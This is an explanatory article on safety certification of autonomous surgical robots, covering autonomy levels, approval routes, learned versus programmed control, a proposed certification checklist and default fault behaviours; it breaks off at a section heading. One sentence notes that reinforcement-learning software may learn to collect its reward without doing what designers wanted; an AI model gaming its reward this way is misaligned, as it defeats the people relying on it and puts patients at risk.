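# Safety certification of autonomous surgical robots: default behaviours, recovery plans, independent checks and audit logs

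## Autonomous surgical robots and how medical devices are approved

A surgical robot uses computer-controlled motors to position or move an instrument in a patient's body. Most copy the hand movements of a surgeon at a console, but an autonomous surgical robot chooses and carries out part of the operation itself while a surgeon supervises. Safety certification is the process in which an outside organisation examines the robot and its maker's evidence before hospitals may use it. For a robot that only copies, the examiner can concentrate on whether the motors, wiring and software reproduce the surgeon's movements accurately. Certifying an autonomous robot also requires judging its choices, which regulators have much less practice doing.

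### Copying a hand and making a decision

The best-known copying robot is the da Vinci system, which reached the US market for keyhole surgery in 2000. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017) describes how it works. The surgeon sits at a console with hand controls and a camera view, and the instruments inside the patient follow the controls. The computer translates each hand movement into rotations of many joints but starts no movement of its own. According to Yip and Das, the da Vinci was capable of fully autonomous motion but lacked permission for it.

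Two orthopaedic robots differ in how much they do on their own. ROBODOC mills a cavity in bone for an implant. Its software computes the cutting route from a CT scan, the surgeon checks the route, and the robot then mills on its own. With the MAKO system, the surgeon holds the cutter and pushes it through the bone, and the robotic arm resists only when the tool reaches the edge of the planned cavity. Yip and Das saw little technological reason for the surgeon to hold the tool. They attributed this design to the approval process and to how much of the procedure seemed safe to hand over to a computer.

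A robot's appearance does not show how autonomous it is. In July 2026, two humanoid robots at the University of California San Diego performed surgery with no doctor beside them, but surgeons controlled every movement from elsewhere (Curl, 2026, *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*). For certification purposes, those robots were closer to the da Vinci than to ROBODOC.

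### Levels of autonomy

Engineers grade autonomy from 0 to 5, starting from four functions that a human or machine must perform in any operation: generating the options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. This division comes from IEC/TR 60601-4-1, an international technical report on medical electrical equipment. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (2026) uses it to specify which functions a robotic assistant may take over and which stay with the surgeon. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) based their version of the scale on the same functions in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*. The examples in the table are devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed onto the market.

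| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The surgeon does everything, without a robot | Ordinary manual surgery |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon controls every movement directly and continuously; the robot steadies, filters or constrains | da Vinci |
| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon supplies the plan and starts the task; the robot executes it | AquaBeam |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot proposes plans for this patient; the surgeon selects or revises one; the robot executes it | TSolution One |
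| 4, high-level autonomy | The robot generates and selects the plan; the surgeon approves it and supervises; the robot makes minor changes as it goes | None |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot plans and operates without needing approval or help | None |

AquaBeam removes excess prostate tissue with a water jet. The surgeon outlines the tissue to remove and sets the angle and depth, and the robot then moves the jet within those limits. TSolution One, a bone-milling robot from the company that sold ROBODOC, automates more of the work because its planning software works out a procedure for each patient's anatomy. The surgeon reviews the plan, then watches the monitor and the cutter while the robot mills.

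Lee and colleagues allow a level 4 robot to ask the surgeon for help when its uncertainty is too large to guarantee safety, but they also require it to be able to finish the procedure if the surgeon never steps in. It isn't obvious how a designer could satisfy both conditions.

Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records in FDA databases and identified 49 distinct surgical robots with clearances between 2015 and 2023. They placed 42 of them (86%) at autonomy level 1, four (8%) at level 2 and three (6%) at level 3. The three at level 3 were TSolution One; iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0, a prostate biopsy robot; and ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles for transplants. None reached level 4 or 5.

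The total has grown since. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported US clearances in December 2025 for Medtronic's Hugo and CMR Surgical's Versius Plus. In July 2026 the FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's Ottava, a robot built into the operating table, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Johnson & Johnson’s robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization* (2026). Surgeons work all three from a console, so they belong with the large group at level 1. The newest overall figure, more than 50 robotic systems with US marketing authorisation, comes from an FDA workshop on autonomous and remotely operated devices held on 2 and 3 December 2026, as reported in *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 49, because Lee and colleagues left out some robots,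 such as those for radiotherapy, which make no incision, and the newer total may not have done the same. Researchers still use the older count for the spread over levels, as Shahid, Fatima and colleagues did in August 2026 in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*.

The levels are less settled than the percentages suggest. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, a paper on the future of the operating room, put robotic bone milling at level 4, while Lee and colleagues put it at level 3. They agree on what the machine does but classify it by different criteria. Gumbs and colleagues consider who physically changes the tissue, which in bone milling is the robot, once the surgeon has validated the plan. They apply the same reasoning to laser eye surgery, and they call the cardiac pacemaker level 5 "in all but name" because it senses, decides and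 acts for years with no clinician involved. Lee and colleagues consider who makes the plan and who selects it. They place a milling robot at level 3 if it must wait for a surgeon to accept its plan, because the surgeon makes the selection.

Researchers using the same scale can still classify a robot differently. *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) repeats Lee and colleagues' count using the same scale. The original count puts AquaBeam at level 2, but the 2025 paper puts it at level 3 because it carries out the procedure without direct, real-time control. Judged by who plans the procedure, AquaBeam belongs at level 2, because the surgeon draws the contours.

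The who-plans test seems the more useful of the two for certification because it shows where decisions are made. But a robot's autonomy level is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Lee and colleagues grade each robot by its most autonomous feature, so their level 2 includes both AquaBeam, which cuts tissue away, and Senhance, a keyhole surgery robot whose automation consists largely of moving the camera. They concede that risk ultimately depends on the procedure.

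### Programmed and learned behaviour

The level also does not specify how the robot chooses its actions. A model-based method uses explicit equations, rules or recorded medical knowledge, while a data-driven method learns from examples. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), a paper on removing kidney tumours, states that model-based methods favour predictability and safety, whereas data-driven methods adapt and scale better.

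Bone suited the model-based approach because it is stiff, so a plan made from an earlier scan still fits once the robot has located a few landmarks. Soft tissue stretches, slides and bleeds. Rule-based control handles this poorly, as Shahid and colleagues describe, so researchers have turned to machine learning. Learning has also been applied to bone, as in *ArthroCut* (2026), which presents a learned system for cutting bone in knee replacements.

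One common way to teach a robot is by demonstration, also known as imitation learning. A surgeon performs a task many times through a copying robot while a computer records the camera picture and the movement of the instruments. Every recorded instant gives a pair: what the camera showed, and what the surgeon did next. Engineers then take a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers (the weights). A picture goes in and a movement comes out. At first the movements are useless. The training program compares each one with what the surgeon did and nudges every weight in the direction that shrinks the difference. In its simplest form, training searches for the weights θ that minimise

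Σ ‖π_θ(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

where oᵢ is the picture at instant i, aᵢ is the surgeon's movement and π_θ(oᵢ) is the network's. After training, the robot runs the network over and over, many times a second, each time taking a fresh picture and making a small movement. *SurgVIL* (2026) seeks to scale this kind of learning up with openly available videos of operations.

In reinforcement learning, the software learns by trying actions, usually in a simulator, and receiving a numerical reward when they turn out well. It does not need a teacher's movements to copy. A known weakness of this method is that the software may learn to collect the reward without doing what the designers wanted.

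An engineer who wants to know when a programmed milling robot will stop can look for the condition in its code. A learned system's code contains no such condition. It describes only multiplications and additions, and the same code would run a network that had learned to tie knots. Only the weights would differ, and no single entry in that list of several million numbers means "stop if the artery is out of sight". Anyone with the file can compute what the network will do with a given picture, but they have to do so picture by picture, and no test set contains every picture an operation can produce. The robot's small errors make this worse, because they carry it into positions that the surgeon's demonstrations never included.

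Simulator results are an unreliable substitute for tests on physical robots. Shahid and colleagues found seven studies that measured the same learned skill in simulation and on a physical robot. The physical robot's success rate ranged from 10 percentage points higher than in simulation to 50 points lower. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies in their review reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification (a mathematical proof about what the software can do) or an evaluation designed around regulators' requirements. They found no case of a robot autonomously performing a task inside a living person that it had learned through reinforcement learning.

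Autonomy in the clinic has so far been mostly programmed, as Gumbs and colleagues acknowledge, but learned software is starting to appear in limited roles. Lee and colleagues found machine learning in the FDA documents of two of their 49 robots, where it helped with tasks such as moving the camera, taking measurements and lining up the patient with the scan. The makers of three more, including ARTAS iX, advertised machine learning that the FDA summaries did not mention. In the FDA presentation *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, Agler (2026) describes a newer example, Moon Surgical's Maestro, whose learned software recognises the surgeon's instruments and moves the camera to keep a chosen one in the centre of the picture. Maestro probably belongs at level 2, by the same reasoning that put Senhance there. That would place it at the same level as AquaBeam, even though nobody can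 determine Maestro's behaviour by reading its code.

### What approval means

Approval, in the everyday sense, is permission to sell a device for a stated use after someone other than the manufacturer has reviewed the evidence. It covers the use as well as the machine, so the da Vinci could be approved to copy a surgeon's hand movements but not to move by itself. It also guarantees less than patients may assume, since clearance does not ensure better outcomes or extend to every type of procedure (Surgical Robotics Technology, *FDA Approved Surgical Robots*, 2025).

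In the United States, the FDA grants permission to sell medical devices. It sorts them into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk), and the class largely determines the route to market. Most surgical robots have taken the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. If no predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can make a De Novo request. The FDA then assesses the device on its own risks, and a successful device can serve as the predicate for later ones. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, the most demanding route, in which the manufacturer must demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly. Strictly speaking, the term "approval" applies only to this last route, while a device that succeeds through 510(k) is "cleared".

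The FDA authorised 44 of the 49 robots in the review through 510(k) and five, including AquaBeam, through De Novo. It treated all of them as class II, following the precedent set by the early copying robots. Only 19 submissions included clinical test data, though these covered all three robots at level 3 and three of the four at level 2. Lee and colleagues worry about "predicate creep", in which each device differs only a little from its predecessor but the last in the chain differs a great deal from the first. Agler warns manufacturers that adding autonomy may change a device's class, so a class II device may then need premarket approval.

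In the European Union, medical devices above the lowest risk class are certified by expert organisations called notified bodies rather than by a single agency like the FDA. National authorities designate these bodies under the Medical Device Regulation, and many are private companies. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines the device's technical file. If satisfied, it issues a certificate that allows the manufacturer to put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the Union. Gumbs and colleagues object that the regulation assumes a device stays the same after certification, when software that learns may change.

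Reviewers in the US and Europe use terms from engineering standards. In ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. The spinning cutter of a bone-milling robot is a hazard whenever it runs. The risk depends on how often the patient's leg might shift in its clamp while the cutter turns, and on what the cutter would then hit. Because the robot has to cut bone, the manufacturer can rarely remove the hazard and works mostly on lowering the probability or severity of harm.

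The main safety standard for medical electrical equipment, IEC 60601-1, requires a device to remain acceptably safe when any single fault occurs, such as one broken sensor or one protective measure that has stopped working. If the sensor that measures the angle of a robot's elbow fails, for example, the controller can detect that its reading disagrees with a second sensor on the same joint and stop the arm. This approach suits components but fits learned software badly, because a neural network can misread a picture when no part of it is broken and every weight still has the value that training gave it.

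### Removing a gallbladder

Gallbladder removal is a useful example because it is common (in 2015 the FDA listed it among the usual procedures for robotic devices) and research groups have already automated its central step, clipping and cutting one duct and one artery.

The gallbladder is a pear-shaped sac on the underside of the liver that stores bile, a digestive fluid. A short tube, the cystic duct, connects it to the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine. The cystic artery supplies the gallbladder with blood and usually branches off a larger artery that runs to the liver. The cystic duct and artery are only a few millimetres wide and run close together through fat and fibrous tissue. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon has to cut through both without damaging the main bile duct or the liver's own artery.

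In the keyhole version, the team inflates the abdomen with carbon dioxide and passes a camera and long thin instruments through a few small incisions. One instrument grips the gallbladder and lifts it, which stretches the duct and the artery into view. The surgeon clears away the surrounding tissue and frees the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver, until exactly two structures can be seen entering the gallbladder. Surgeons call this the critical view of safety. They close small clips across the duct, typically two on the side that will stay in the body and one on the gallbladder side, and cut between them. They do the same for the artery. Finally, they peel the gallbladder off the liver and remove it in a bag through one of the incisions.

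A robot might take over once the two structures are clear. It would have to tell the duct from the artery in the camera image and choose clip positions that leave room for the scissors. It would then bring the jaws of the clip applier fully around each structure, close them, confirm that the clips hold, change instruments and cut. A single robot can combine data-driven and model-based methods, for example by using a neural network to recognise the structures and a written rule to prevent any cut until three closed clips are in place. Its level of autonomy is 2 if the surgeon marks the spot for every clip, 3 if the robot proposes the spots and the surgeon accepts or moves them, and 4 if the robot picks the spots itself and the surgeon only approves the plan and watches.

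The cut is brief, but it cannot be undone. Until the scissors close, the surgeon can still remove the robot's clips and place them again. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, distinguishes surgical technology from diagnostic software because guidance during an operation leads to irreversible actions, whereas a doctor may still catch and correct a mistaken diagnosis.

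## The proposal to certify a robot's decisions

In *Design for Interpretability* (2021), Fiazza and Fiorini, roboticists at the University of Verona in Italy, listed what a certifier should verify before a surgical robot makes its own choices. It is a position paper of a few pages with no experiment, so its worth depends on its argument.

### From contact forces to clinical judgement

The argument starts from how engineers usually show that a machine is safe. They design it to do its job, list the hazards and add safeguards. Wherever the machine touches a person, they set limits on quantities such as pressure and temperature and show that it stays within them. They can treat software in a similar way if they can map its possible states and show that the robot stays in states that cannot lead to a known error.

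Fiazza and Fiorini think this method is inadequate for surgery, because the environment inside a patient is uncontrolled, the robot repeats very little, and the right action depends on context. The main errors therefore come from how the robot, the team and the information interact, whereas existing standards deal mostly with physical contact. For example, a clip applier can close with the right force on the wrong tube. At autonomy level 4, they write, the robot is "in fact practicing medicine". They conclude that certification should examine how the robot decides, and they expect it to overlap substantially with the way medical boards license surgeons.

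The argument also applies at level 3, because a robot that proposes clip positions has already made a clinical judgement, even if a surgeon then approves the positions.

On their account, a certifier should verify at least the following:

1. The robot has a logically consistent hierarchy of default behaviours, and the circumstances settle unambiguously which one applies. People can know in advance, with certainty, what the robot will do by default in any given error condition.
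2. The robot logs the data it needs during the operation to work out correct recovery actions for rare and unexpected, but foreseeable, events. It also has recovery plans calculated beforehand, and algorithms that adjust those plans during the operation within an acceptable delay.
3. Methods based on models and recorded knowledge independently check the conclusions that the robot reaches by data-driven methods.
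4. Comprehensive audit logs allow investigators to reconstruct the decisions made during a given operation and to confirm what the robot told the human user, and when.

Fiazza and Fiorini call these features a foundation. They expect most of the work to go into validating the decision-making software and making its behaviour predictable. They also require all relevant information to be available when a decision is made. They give no thresholds, so a certifier would have to decide how long a delay is acceptable and how independent the checks must be.

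### Safety and responsibility

Safety is a matter of whether the patient comes to harm, not who is accountable for it, so a surgeon can be fully responsible for a robot that is not safe at all. Fiazza and Fiorini think regulation has confused safety with responsibility, and that this has had bad effects on design.

Under current rules, as they describe them, a physician's decision is acceptable by default, but a manufacturer must prove that a machine's decision is correct within some margin of risk. The machine's allowed error is sometimes several orders of magnitude smaller than a physician's, and nobody has a systematic method for evaluating its output. This last problem remains. In an abstract reproduced in SurgRob's *Article intro* (2026), the certification company TÜV SÜD still complains of a lack of standardised benchmarks for real-world performance.

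The easiest way to avoid the burden is to leave the decision with the surgeon, which Fiazza and Fiorini call "offsetting to the human". *Is a Medical Robot Really a Robot*, a trade article in Medical Design Briefs, describes the same incentive for manufacturers, who have to validate only the robot's performance, and not anyone's clinical abilities, if the clinician decides. The MAKO bone robot may be an example, since Yip and Das attributed its hand-held cutter partly to the approval process.

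Offsetting does harm mainly because surgeons often can't check what they approve, since they have no better clinical information than the machine. Suppose a robot combines the camera picture with an earlier scan and labels one tube as the cystic duct. A surgeon who sees only the camera picture has little to test that label against. Fiazza and Fiorini expect such users to end up trusting the output they are supposed to oversee, especially because nobody can watch attentively for hours.

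Under the proposal, the surgeon provides temporary support for an unfinished robot. The surgeon does whatever the robot cannot yet do well, watches for trouble and takes over by ordinary keyhole or open surgery if the robot fails. The model is a driving lesson, in which the instructor has a second set of controls until the learner earns a licence. Users are responsible only for following the rules of the interface between themselves and the robot. Responsibility for the system falls on its developers and, more surprisingly, on the certification officers. The proposal does not explain how a court would apply this to a regulator's staff.

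Their separation of the two ideas is also not entirely clean, because they conclude that nobody can guarantee a system's safety without knowing precisely how to assign responsibility for violations. This conclusion is consistent with the separation only if "responsibility" here means traceability and not blame. An engineer who cannot find the decision that caused an error can patch the error's effects but cannot remove its cause.

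### An assume-guarantee contract for clipping and cutting

To make errors traceable, Fiazza and Fiorini suggest writing the interface as assume-guarantee contracts. Such a contract states what a component may rely on and what it promises in return when those assumptions hold. Write M for all the behaviours the component can produce, A for the behaviours in which the assumptions hold, and G for those in which the guarantees hold. The component honours the contract if

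M ∩ A ⊆ G

or, in words, if everything it does under the assumptions also meets the guarantees.

Fiazza and Fiorini do not write out a contract, but one for a level 3 robot about to clip and cut during the gallbladder operation could look like this. The figures are illustrative; a manufacturer would have to derive real ones from tests.

| Part of the contract | Clause | Who answers for a breach |
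|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The surgeon has correctly marked the duct and the artery on the screen | Surgical team |
| Assumption | At least 12 mm of each tube is free of other tissue, and neither tube is wider than 6 mm | Surgical team |
| Assumption | Nobody moves the instrument holding the gallbladder by more than 2 mm | Surgical team |
| Guarantee | Every clip closes within 1 mm of the position the surgeon accepted | Robot's developers |
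| Guarantee | The scissors never close before three closed clips are on the tube, and they cut at least 1 mm from the nearest clip | Robot's developers |
| Guarantee | The robot never pulls on a tube with a force above 1 newton | Robot's developers |

Suppose a clip closes 3 mm from the accepted position. If the log shows that the assumptions held and the gallbladder stayed still, the robot failed to meet its guarantee and the developers need to find the fault. If the log shows that an assistant moved the gallbladder 5 mm while the jaws were closing, the team broke an assumption and the guarantee about clip positions no longer applied.

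That second verdict should concern a certifier, because a robot that keeps clipping a moving target is dangerous regardless of who moved it. Under the contract's logic alone, a broken assumption releases the robot from every guarantee. Designers therefore need a fallback contract with weaker assumptions. It might assume only that the robot has power and a camera picture, and guarantee that the robot will detect any shift above 2 mm, stop within 0.2 seconds and report the reason to the team within one second. If the robot kept clipping after such a shift, both sides are in breach and each has something to correct.

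The clause about marking the tubes is harder to assess. Suppose the surgeon marks the main bile duct as the cystic duct, and the robot clips it within a millimetre of the accepted position. The contract makes the team responsible for that injury, which is fair if the surgeon identified the duct. But if the robot proposed the labels and the surgeon accepted them using an image no better than the robot's own, the clause again shifts responsibility to the human. By Fiazza and Fiorini's own principle, the robot would then have to guarantee the identification.

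Such a guarantee could only be statistical, for instance that the robot labels both tubes correctly in 9,999 operations out of 10,000. A single wrong label would not prove a breach, since the guarantee allows for one. Contracts work well for distance, force and time, but much less well for recognising anatomy, where a wrong decision does the most damage.

### Interpretable parts or explanations afterwards

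Fiazza and Fiorini's most restrictive demand is that designers give up black boxes, because a contract also needs decisions that people can follow. A black box is a component, typically a neural network, whose inputs and outputs people can see, but not the reasons for its decisions. Designers can make one less opaque in two broad ways.

With post-hoc interpretability, engineers leave the network as it is and examine it afterwards. For example, they may produce a heatmap of the parts of the camera image that most influenced the result. *Unveiling the Algorithm*, a review of explainable AI in surgery, favours post-hoc tools such as heatmaps, comparisons with similar cases and measures of each input's influence. It recommends them both to earn surgeons' trust and to justify decisions later in case reviews and litigation.

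In model-based interpretability, which Fiazza and Fiorini prefer, the designer restricts the network to building blocks that have a known meaning. One network might measure the width of a tube and another the length that is free of tissue, and a written rule would then determine whether there is room for three clips. If the robot clips a tube that is too short, an engineer can see whether the measurement or the rule was wrong. A heatmap would show that the duct influenced the network's answer, but the same heatmap could accompany a wrong answer. Opacity also matters more in a robot than in advisory software. *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* points out that a robot can turn an opaque recommendation directly into a movement.

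The preference is reasonable, but Fiazza and Fiorini offer little evidence that it is practical. The example they cite of a network restricted to interpretable building blocks comes from economics, where the inputs are tables of figures rather than endoscope images of wet, moving tissue.

For an example closer to surgery, *Design for Interpretability* cites earlier work from Verona that Fiorini co-authored. In *Autonomous task planning and situation awareness in robotic surgery*, Ginesi, Meli and colleagues (2020) built a robot whose planner reasons from written logical rules. A separate module identifies failures and explains them to a human supervisor, and the planner then works out how to recover. *Design for Interpretability* recommends very nearly the same design. Ginesi and colleagues validated the robot on versions of the peg-and-ring exercise, a standard training task for surgeons,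 without using living tissue.

### The learned robots of 2025 and 2026

The most capable experimental systems since then have used machine learning. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) automated the step in the contract above, clipping and cutting the duct and artery of a gallbladder. They trained their software on about 18,000 demonstrations with more than 30 pig gallbladders outside the body, then tested it on eight new ones. It succeeded on all eight without human help. But eight is a small sample, and a robot that failed three times in ten would still have about a 6% chance of eight successes in a row.

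Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, moved on to living animals. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments, recorded 849 usable demonstrations of appendix removal in four rabbits, and used these to train a neural network to move two robot arms. The robot then operated on four other rabbits, dividing the tissue with an electric current, and completed the operation in three. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the network could act, and the surgeon finished by hand.

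If certifiers insisted on interpretable components throughout, they would have to reject both machines. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes much the same dilemma in robots that reason about ethics. Engineers can verify rule-based methods before use, but these methods suit limited domains where designers can predict the situations that will arise, and it is not clear that abdominal surgery is one of them.

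One reply is to put interpretable layers around the learned parts, as *SRT-H* partly does. One neural network generates an instruction in ordinary language from images of the scene, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and another turns the instruction into movement. A video on the project page shows the clip applier heading for both tubes at once, until an instruction redirects it to one. An investigator could read a log of these instructions, but it would not show why the first network produced them.

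*AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) makes a broader case for modular design, on the ground that modules are easier to validate and audit. Its example is EndoDigest, which combines a learned recogniser of surgical steps with a rule-based component that locates key events. EndoDigest performs well even when individual components are imperfect. However, it condenses videos of operations, so its errors do not injure patients as a surgical robot's could.

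In the rabbit experiment, Yee and colleagues' network needed information about which of four stages the operation had reached: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut or cutting. The stage-recognition software matched the surgeon's judgement at only 24.6% of control steps. Because the stages had plain meanings, the surgeon could supply them by pressing a key, which is an example of Fiazza and Fiorini's scaffolding. The surgeon could not have done this if the stage had existed only as a pattern of numbers inside the network.

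The other response is to leave the network opaque and put external limits on what it can do. Yee and colleagues' robot could switch on the cutting current only if five conditions were met: the network's output passed a threshold, the network requested the current twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed, the system was armed, and an operator's interlock permitted it. Another rule would have stopped the robot if an instrument strayed more than 5 mm from the point where it passed through the abdominal wall. The largest deviation under the network's control was 0.84 mm.

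Outside checks can prevent many bad actions, but they cannot show that the robot chose a good one. None of these conditions concerned which tissue was between the jaws, so a cut through the bowel would have met them just as a cut through the appendix would, provided the jaws were shut.

A contract would also have exposed a weakness in the handovers. Before each run, the surgeon compared the instruments' starting state with the range covered by the demonstrations. All six measurements lay within that range in one of the three successful operations, but only four did in the other two. If the contract had assumed that all six would be in range, its guarantees would not have applied to those two operations.

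The same paper gives some support to Fiazza and Fiorini's distrust of learned software. Yee and colleagues retrained progressively larger parts of the network's image-processing component and compared the resulting versions in simulation. The average error on recorded demonstrations fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strayed more than 10 mm from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. Each version had only 16 runs, but the difference is large. A certifier who looked only at accuracy on recorded data would have preferred the most dangerous version.

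A certifier can keep the four-item checklist without banning black boxes. The requirement for independent checks already presupposes data-driven methods, since otherwise there would be nothing to check. A robot with a learned component can also have default behaviours, recovery plans and logs. However, a certifier who allows such a component loses the direct validation of the decision-making software, and Fiazza and Fiorini thought this validation would be most of the job.

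### The three layers of Fisher and colleagues

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) addressed the same problem for autonomous machines in general, a year before the Verona proposal. It divides a machine's control into three layers, so that certifiers can examine each with suitable methods. The reactions layer handles fast physical feedback, as an aircraft's autopilot does. The rules layer applies explicit regulations to normal situations. The principles layer takes over when something unforeseen happens and may decide to break a rule.

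In a gallbladder operation, the reactions layer would keep the pull on the duct steady as the patient breathes. The rules layer would forbid cutting before three clips are closed. If the artery tore and blood covered the view, the principles layer would have to decide whether to place a clip at once, without the confirmation the rules normally require.

Fiazza and Fiorini want everyone to know with certainty what the robot will do by default in any error condition, but Fisher and colleagues think no list of hazards will cover every situation. They observe that current certification assumes a finite set of hazards that people can identify beforehand and that stays the same throughout the machine's life, and a machine that learns undermines all of these assumptions. A robot that weighs principles in an emergency may do better than one with a fixed response, but nobody can guarantee in advance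 what it will do. For an irreversible cut, a fixed response seems safer to certify, at least while a surgeon is there to handle exceptions.

Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the tools for checking these layers have limits. Engineers can check the rules layer by model checking, in which a program explores every state that a mathematical model of the system can reach, but the result is only as reliable as the model. Researchers have applied model checking to the principles layer too, but less widely, and Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposal for testing that layer by running it.

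Fisher and colleagues' most useful addition is a procedure for deriving certification requirements from human licensing, which Fiazza and Fiorini mention for surgeons in a single sentence. The certifier examines what the licence tests, what is taken for granted in any human, which laws apply and when breaking them is justified, and what the designers of the existing controls assumed about the operator. Things taken for granted are the easiest to miss. No rule requires a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, because any pilot would notice the loss of one, but an engineer has to build that awareness into software. A surgeon's licence must also rest on many such assumptions.

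Fisher and colleagues set aside legal responsibility, which is central to the Verona paper. They also left surgical robots out of their case studies, reasoning that these robots were not allowed enough autonomy.

### Later use of the proposal

The Verona proposal has had little visible influence. The university's repository entry for Fiazza and Fiorini's paper lists seven citations in Scopus and four in Web of Science. Yee and colleagues do not cite the paper, although several of their safeguards would fit its list. No one seems to have published a case of a certifier applying the four items to a robot, or a detailed criticism of them.

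In 2022, Fiazza's *The EU Proposal for Regulating AI* departed from the conclusion of the earlier paper, which she had co-written but did not cite. She repeated that designers must plan for human supervision from the start and noted that there was still no established way to certify machine learning. She also read European data protection law as forbidding level 5 autonomy, the level at which the earlier paper would have removed the scaffolding.

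Two years later, Fiorini helped lead the workshop *Autonomy in Robotics Surgery* at ICRA, a robotics conference, in Yokohama. According to its announcement, the EU's AI Act requires continuous human supervision, so autonomous surgical robots should not operate unattended. In 2021, he and Fiazza had argued that people could not supervise continuously through a long operation and that designers should stop relying on them to do so.

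## Default behaviours when something goes wrong

A factory robot that detects a fault can usually cut the power to its motors and wait, because waiting does not harm a half-welded car door. A surgical robot may be holding living tissue when the fault occurs, and the patient keeps breathing and may be bleeding while the robot is stopped. An emergency stop is therefore not enough to satisfy the first item on Fiazza and Fiorini's list, a hierarchy of default behaviours. A default behaviour is the action the robot takes automatically, without new planning, in a given error condition.

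### When stopping is unsafe

A default behaviour should lead to a safe state, in which the robot and patient can remain for a stated time without unacceptable risk. The definition includes a time because few states in an operation stay safe for long. For instance, surgeons removing a kidney tumour often clamp the kidney's artery to control bleeding. If the robot freezes with the clamp closed, the patient is safe for a while, but the kidney may suffer lasting damage after roughly half an hour without blood. If the robot opens the clamp after the surgeon has cut into the kidney, the patient bleeds at once.

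Stopping a robot arm while its needle is in the liver can injure the patient. The liver slides a centimetre or more with each breath, so the tissue moves around the stationary tip, which can tear a wider hole. The risk also depends on what is near the needle. In *Automated Robotic Needle Puncture for Percutaneous Dilatational Tracheostomy*, Tang, Adorno and colleagues (2026) propose a robot for the puncture through which doctors place a breathing tube in the windpipe. They warn that an inaccurate puncture can cause major bleeding or go through the back wall of the windpipe. If the robot stops with the needle tip inside the windpipe, that wall is directly ahead of the tip.

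In the gallbladder operation, stopping the arm is harmless while the clip applier is still approaching the cystic duct. If the arm stops after the applier's jaws surround the duct, each breath the patient takes pulls the duct against the jaws. If the duct's stiffness is 0.2 newtons per millimetre (an illustrative figure), 10 mm of movement adds 2 newtons of pull, twice the limit in the example contract for clipping and cutting.

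### Five possible responses

| Response | What the robot does | Where it suits | Where it does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Keeps every joint where it is | The instrument touches nothing, or the camera picture is gone | Tissue moves against a rigid instrument |
| Hold force | Follows the tissue and keeps a constant, low push or pull | The jaws surround tissue that moves with breathing | The force sensor is wrong |
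| Release | Opens the jaws | The instrument is pulling too hard | The jaws are stopping a bleed |
| Withdraw | Retraces its path out of the body | The path is clear and the jaws are empty | The instrument is attached to tissue, or is plugging the hole it made |
| Hand over | Gives control to the surgeon | The surgeon is ready and the controls work | The surgeon needs time to understand the situation |

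A robot that freezes keeps its position constant and lets the force vary, while one that holds force lets its position vary. Engineers can sometimes build a force limit into the hardware so that it does not depend on software. Aktas and Franco (2023), in *A force-limiting mechanism for needle insertions*, designed a device that detects when a biopsy needle starts to bend and immediately reduces the force pushing it in.

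Unlike the other four responses, handing over does not specify what the instrument does in the meantime. The surgeon may need half a minute to reach the controls, and the designer must still decide whether the robot grips the duct during that time. A handover therefore always needs one of the other responses alongside it. There seems to be no published experiment that compares the responses on moving tissue, so designers rely mostly on surgical judgement to choose among them.

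### A ranked list of rules

A designer can write the hierarchy as a list of rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". Let a state s consist of the phase of the operation and the fault signals that are currently on. Rule i has a condition Cᵢ, which is the set of states in which it applies, and an action aᵢ. Rule 1 has the highest rank. When several conditions hold at once, the robot follows the highest-ranked rule, so its default in state s is

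d(s) = aₖ, where k is the smallest i for which s ∈ Cᵢ

A certifier can then check four properties:

1. Every error condition is covered. For each error state s, at least one rule has s ∈ Cᵢ.
2. Exactly one behaviour is selected. No two rules of equal rank apply in the same state and demand different actions.
3. The robot can carry out the selected behaviour in the state that triggers it. If R(a) is the set of states in which action a is possible, then s ∈ R(d(s)) for every error state s.
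4. If the behaviour itself fails, the robot moves to a defined lower default, and the chain ends in something that works without the robot.

Fiazza and Fiorini ask for the first two almost directly. They do not spell out the other two, but the certainty they want is of little use without them, because a robot may have a clear instruction to withdraw and no power to carry it out.

### 128 cases in the gallbladder operation

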